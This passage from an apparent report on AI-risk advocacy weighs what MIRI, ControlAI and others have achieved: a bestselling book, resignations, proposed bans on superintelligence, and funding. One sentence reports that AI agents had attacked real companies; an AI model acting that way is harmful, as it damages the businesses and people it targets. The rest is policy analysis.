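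People inside companies can also help create political will, sometimes by resigning. Miotti says that Coxon's resignation alerted lawmakers around the world to the danger. Coxon could have this effect partly because he had worked at Anthropic, but a person can resign from a company only once, and the company then has one fewer employee pressing for caution from within. Whether resigning is worth that loss depends on what the person could have changed by staying, which outsiders rarely know.

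### What the campaigns have achieved

Advocates have gained attention. MIRI's book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list, and millions of people have viewed interviews with its two authors. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI says it is too early to assess the book's impact with confidence or to know how much of this interest will lead to action.

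Evidence that the message changes people's minds is weaker. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that a talk by Soares at Harvard made an impression on the audience, based on a survey taken before and after it. But people who go to a talk about AI risk are unlikely to be typical voters, and answers given straight afterwards don't show whether a change lasts.

Campaigners can also point to proposed legislation. On 8 September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti calls it the first of its kind in the world. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation with similar aims. Passing a bill is much harder than introducing one, and neither proposal restricts anyone yet.

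Advocacy has achieved even less in binding law. Around June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* said that federal attempts to regulate frontier AI safety had so far "yielded no wins". The state laws in California and New York would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

It is also hard to know how much of the political change advocates caused. Hubinger's and Coxon's warnings came after AI agents had attacked real companies and while the public was growing more worried about AI for other reasons. Events such as the release of Mythos also changed what governments were willing to discuss. Sobel introduced his bill the same week Coxon resigned, so he must have been preparing it before the public outcry.

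MIRI's own history makes it even harder to tell whether its campaign worked. It moved into advocacy partly because public opinion was already changing after the release of ChatGPT. Concern would probably have kept growing somewhat without MIRI, so its campaign can't be credited with the whole increase since 2023. But earlier campaigning may have determined how politicians acted on that concern. When lawmakers became alarmed in September 2026, ControlAI had already spent months showing congressional offices a draft bill. Miotti then pressed for legislation, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

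MIRI's 2025 appeal aimed for $6 million and raised about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. Together with the $10 million MIRI expected to have in reserve, this would cover about 20 months at its projected budget, slightly short of its two-year target. Donors may have preferred other groups campaigning for the same thing, so the shortfall doesn't show that the strategy is failing.

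In the same appeal, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work. Campaigners could learn more by briefing a random half of a group of legislative offices, then comparing what the two halves did before briefing the rest. They would still have trouble measuring the effect of a bestselling book or a famous resignation, because those reach every office at once.
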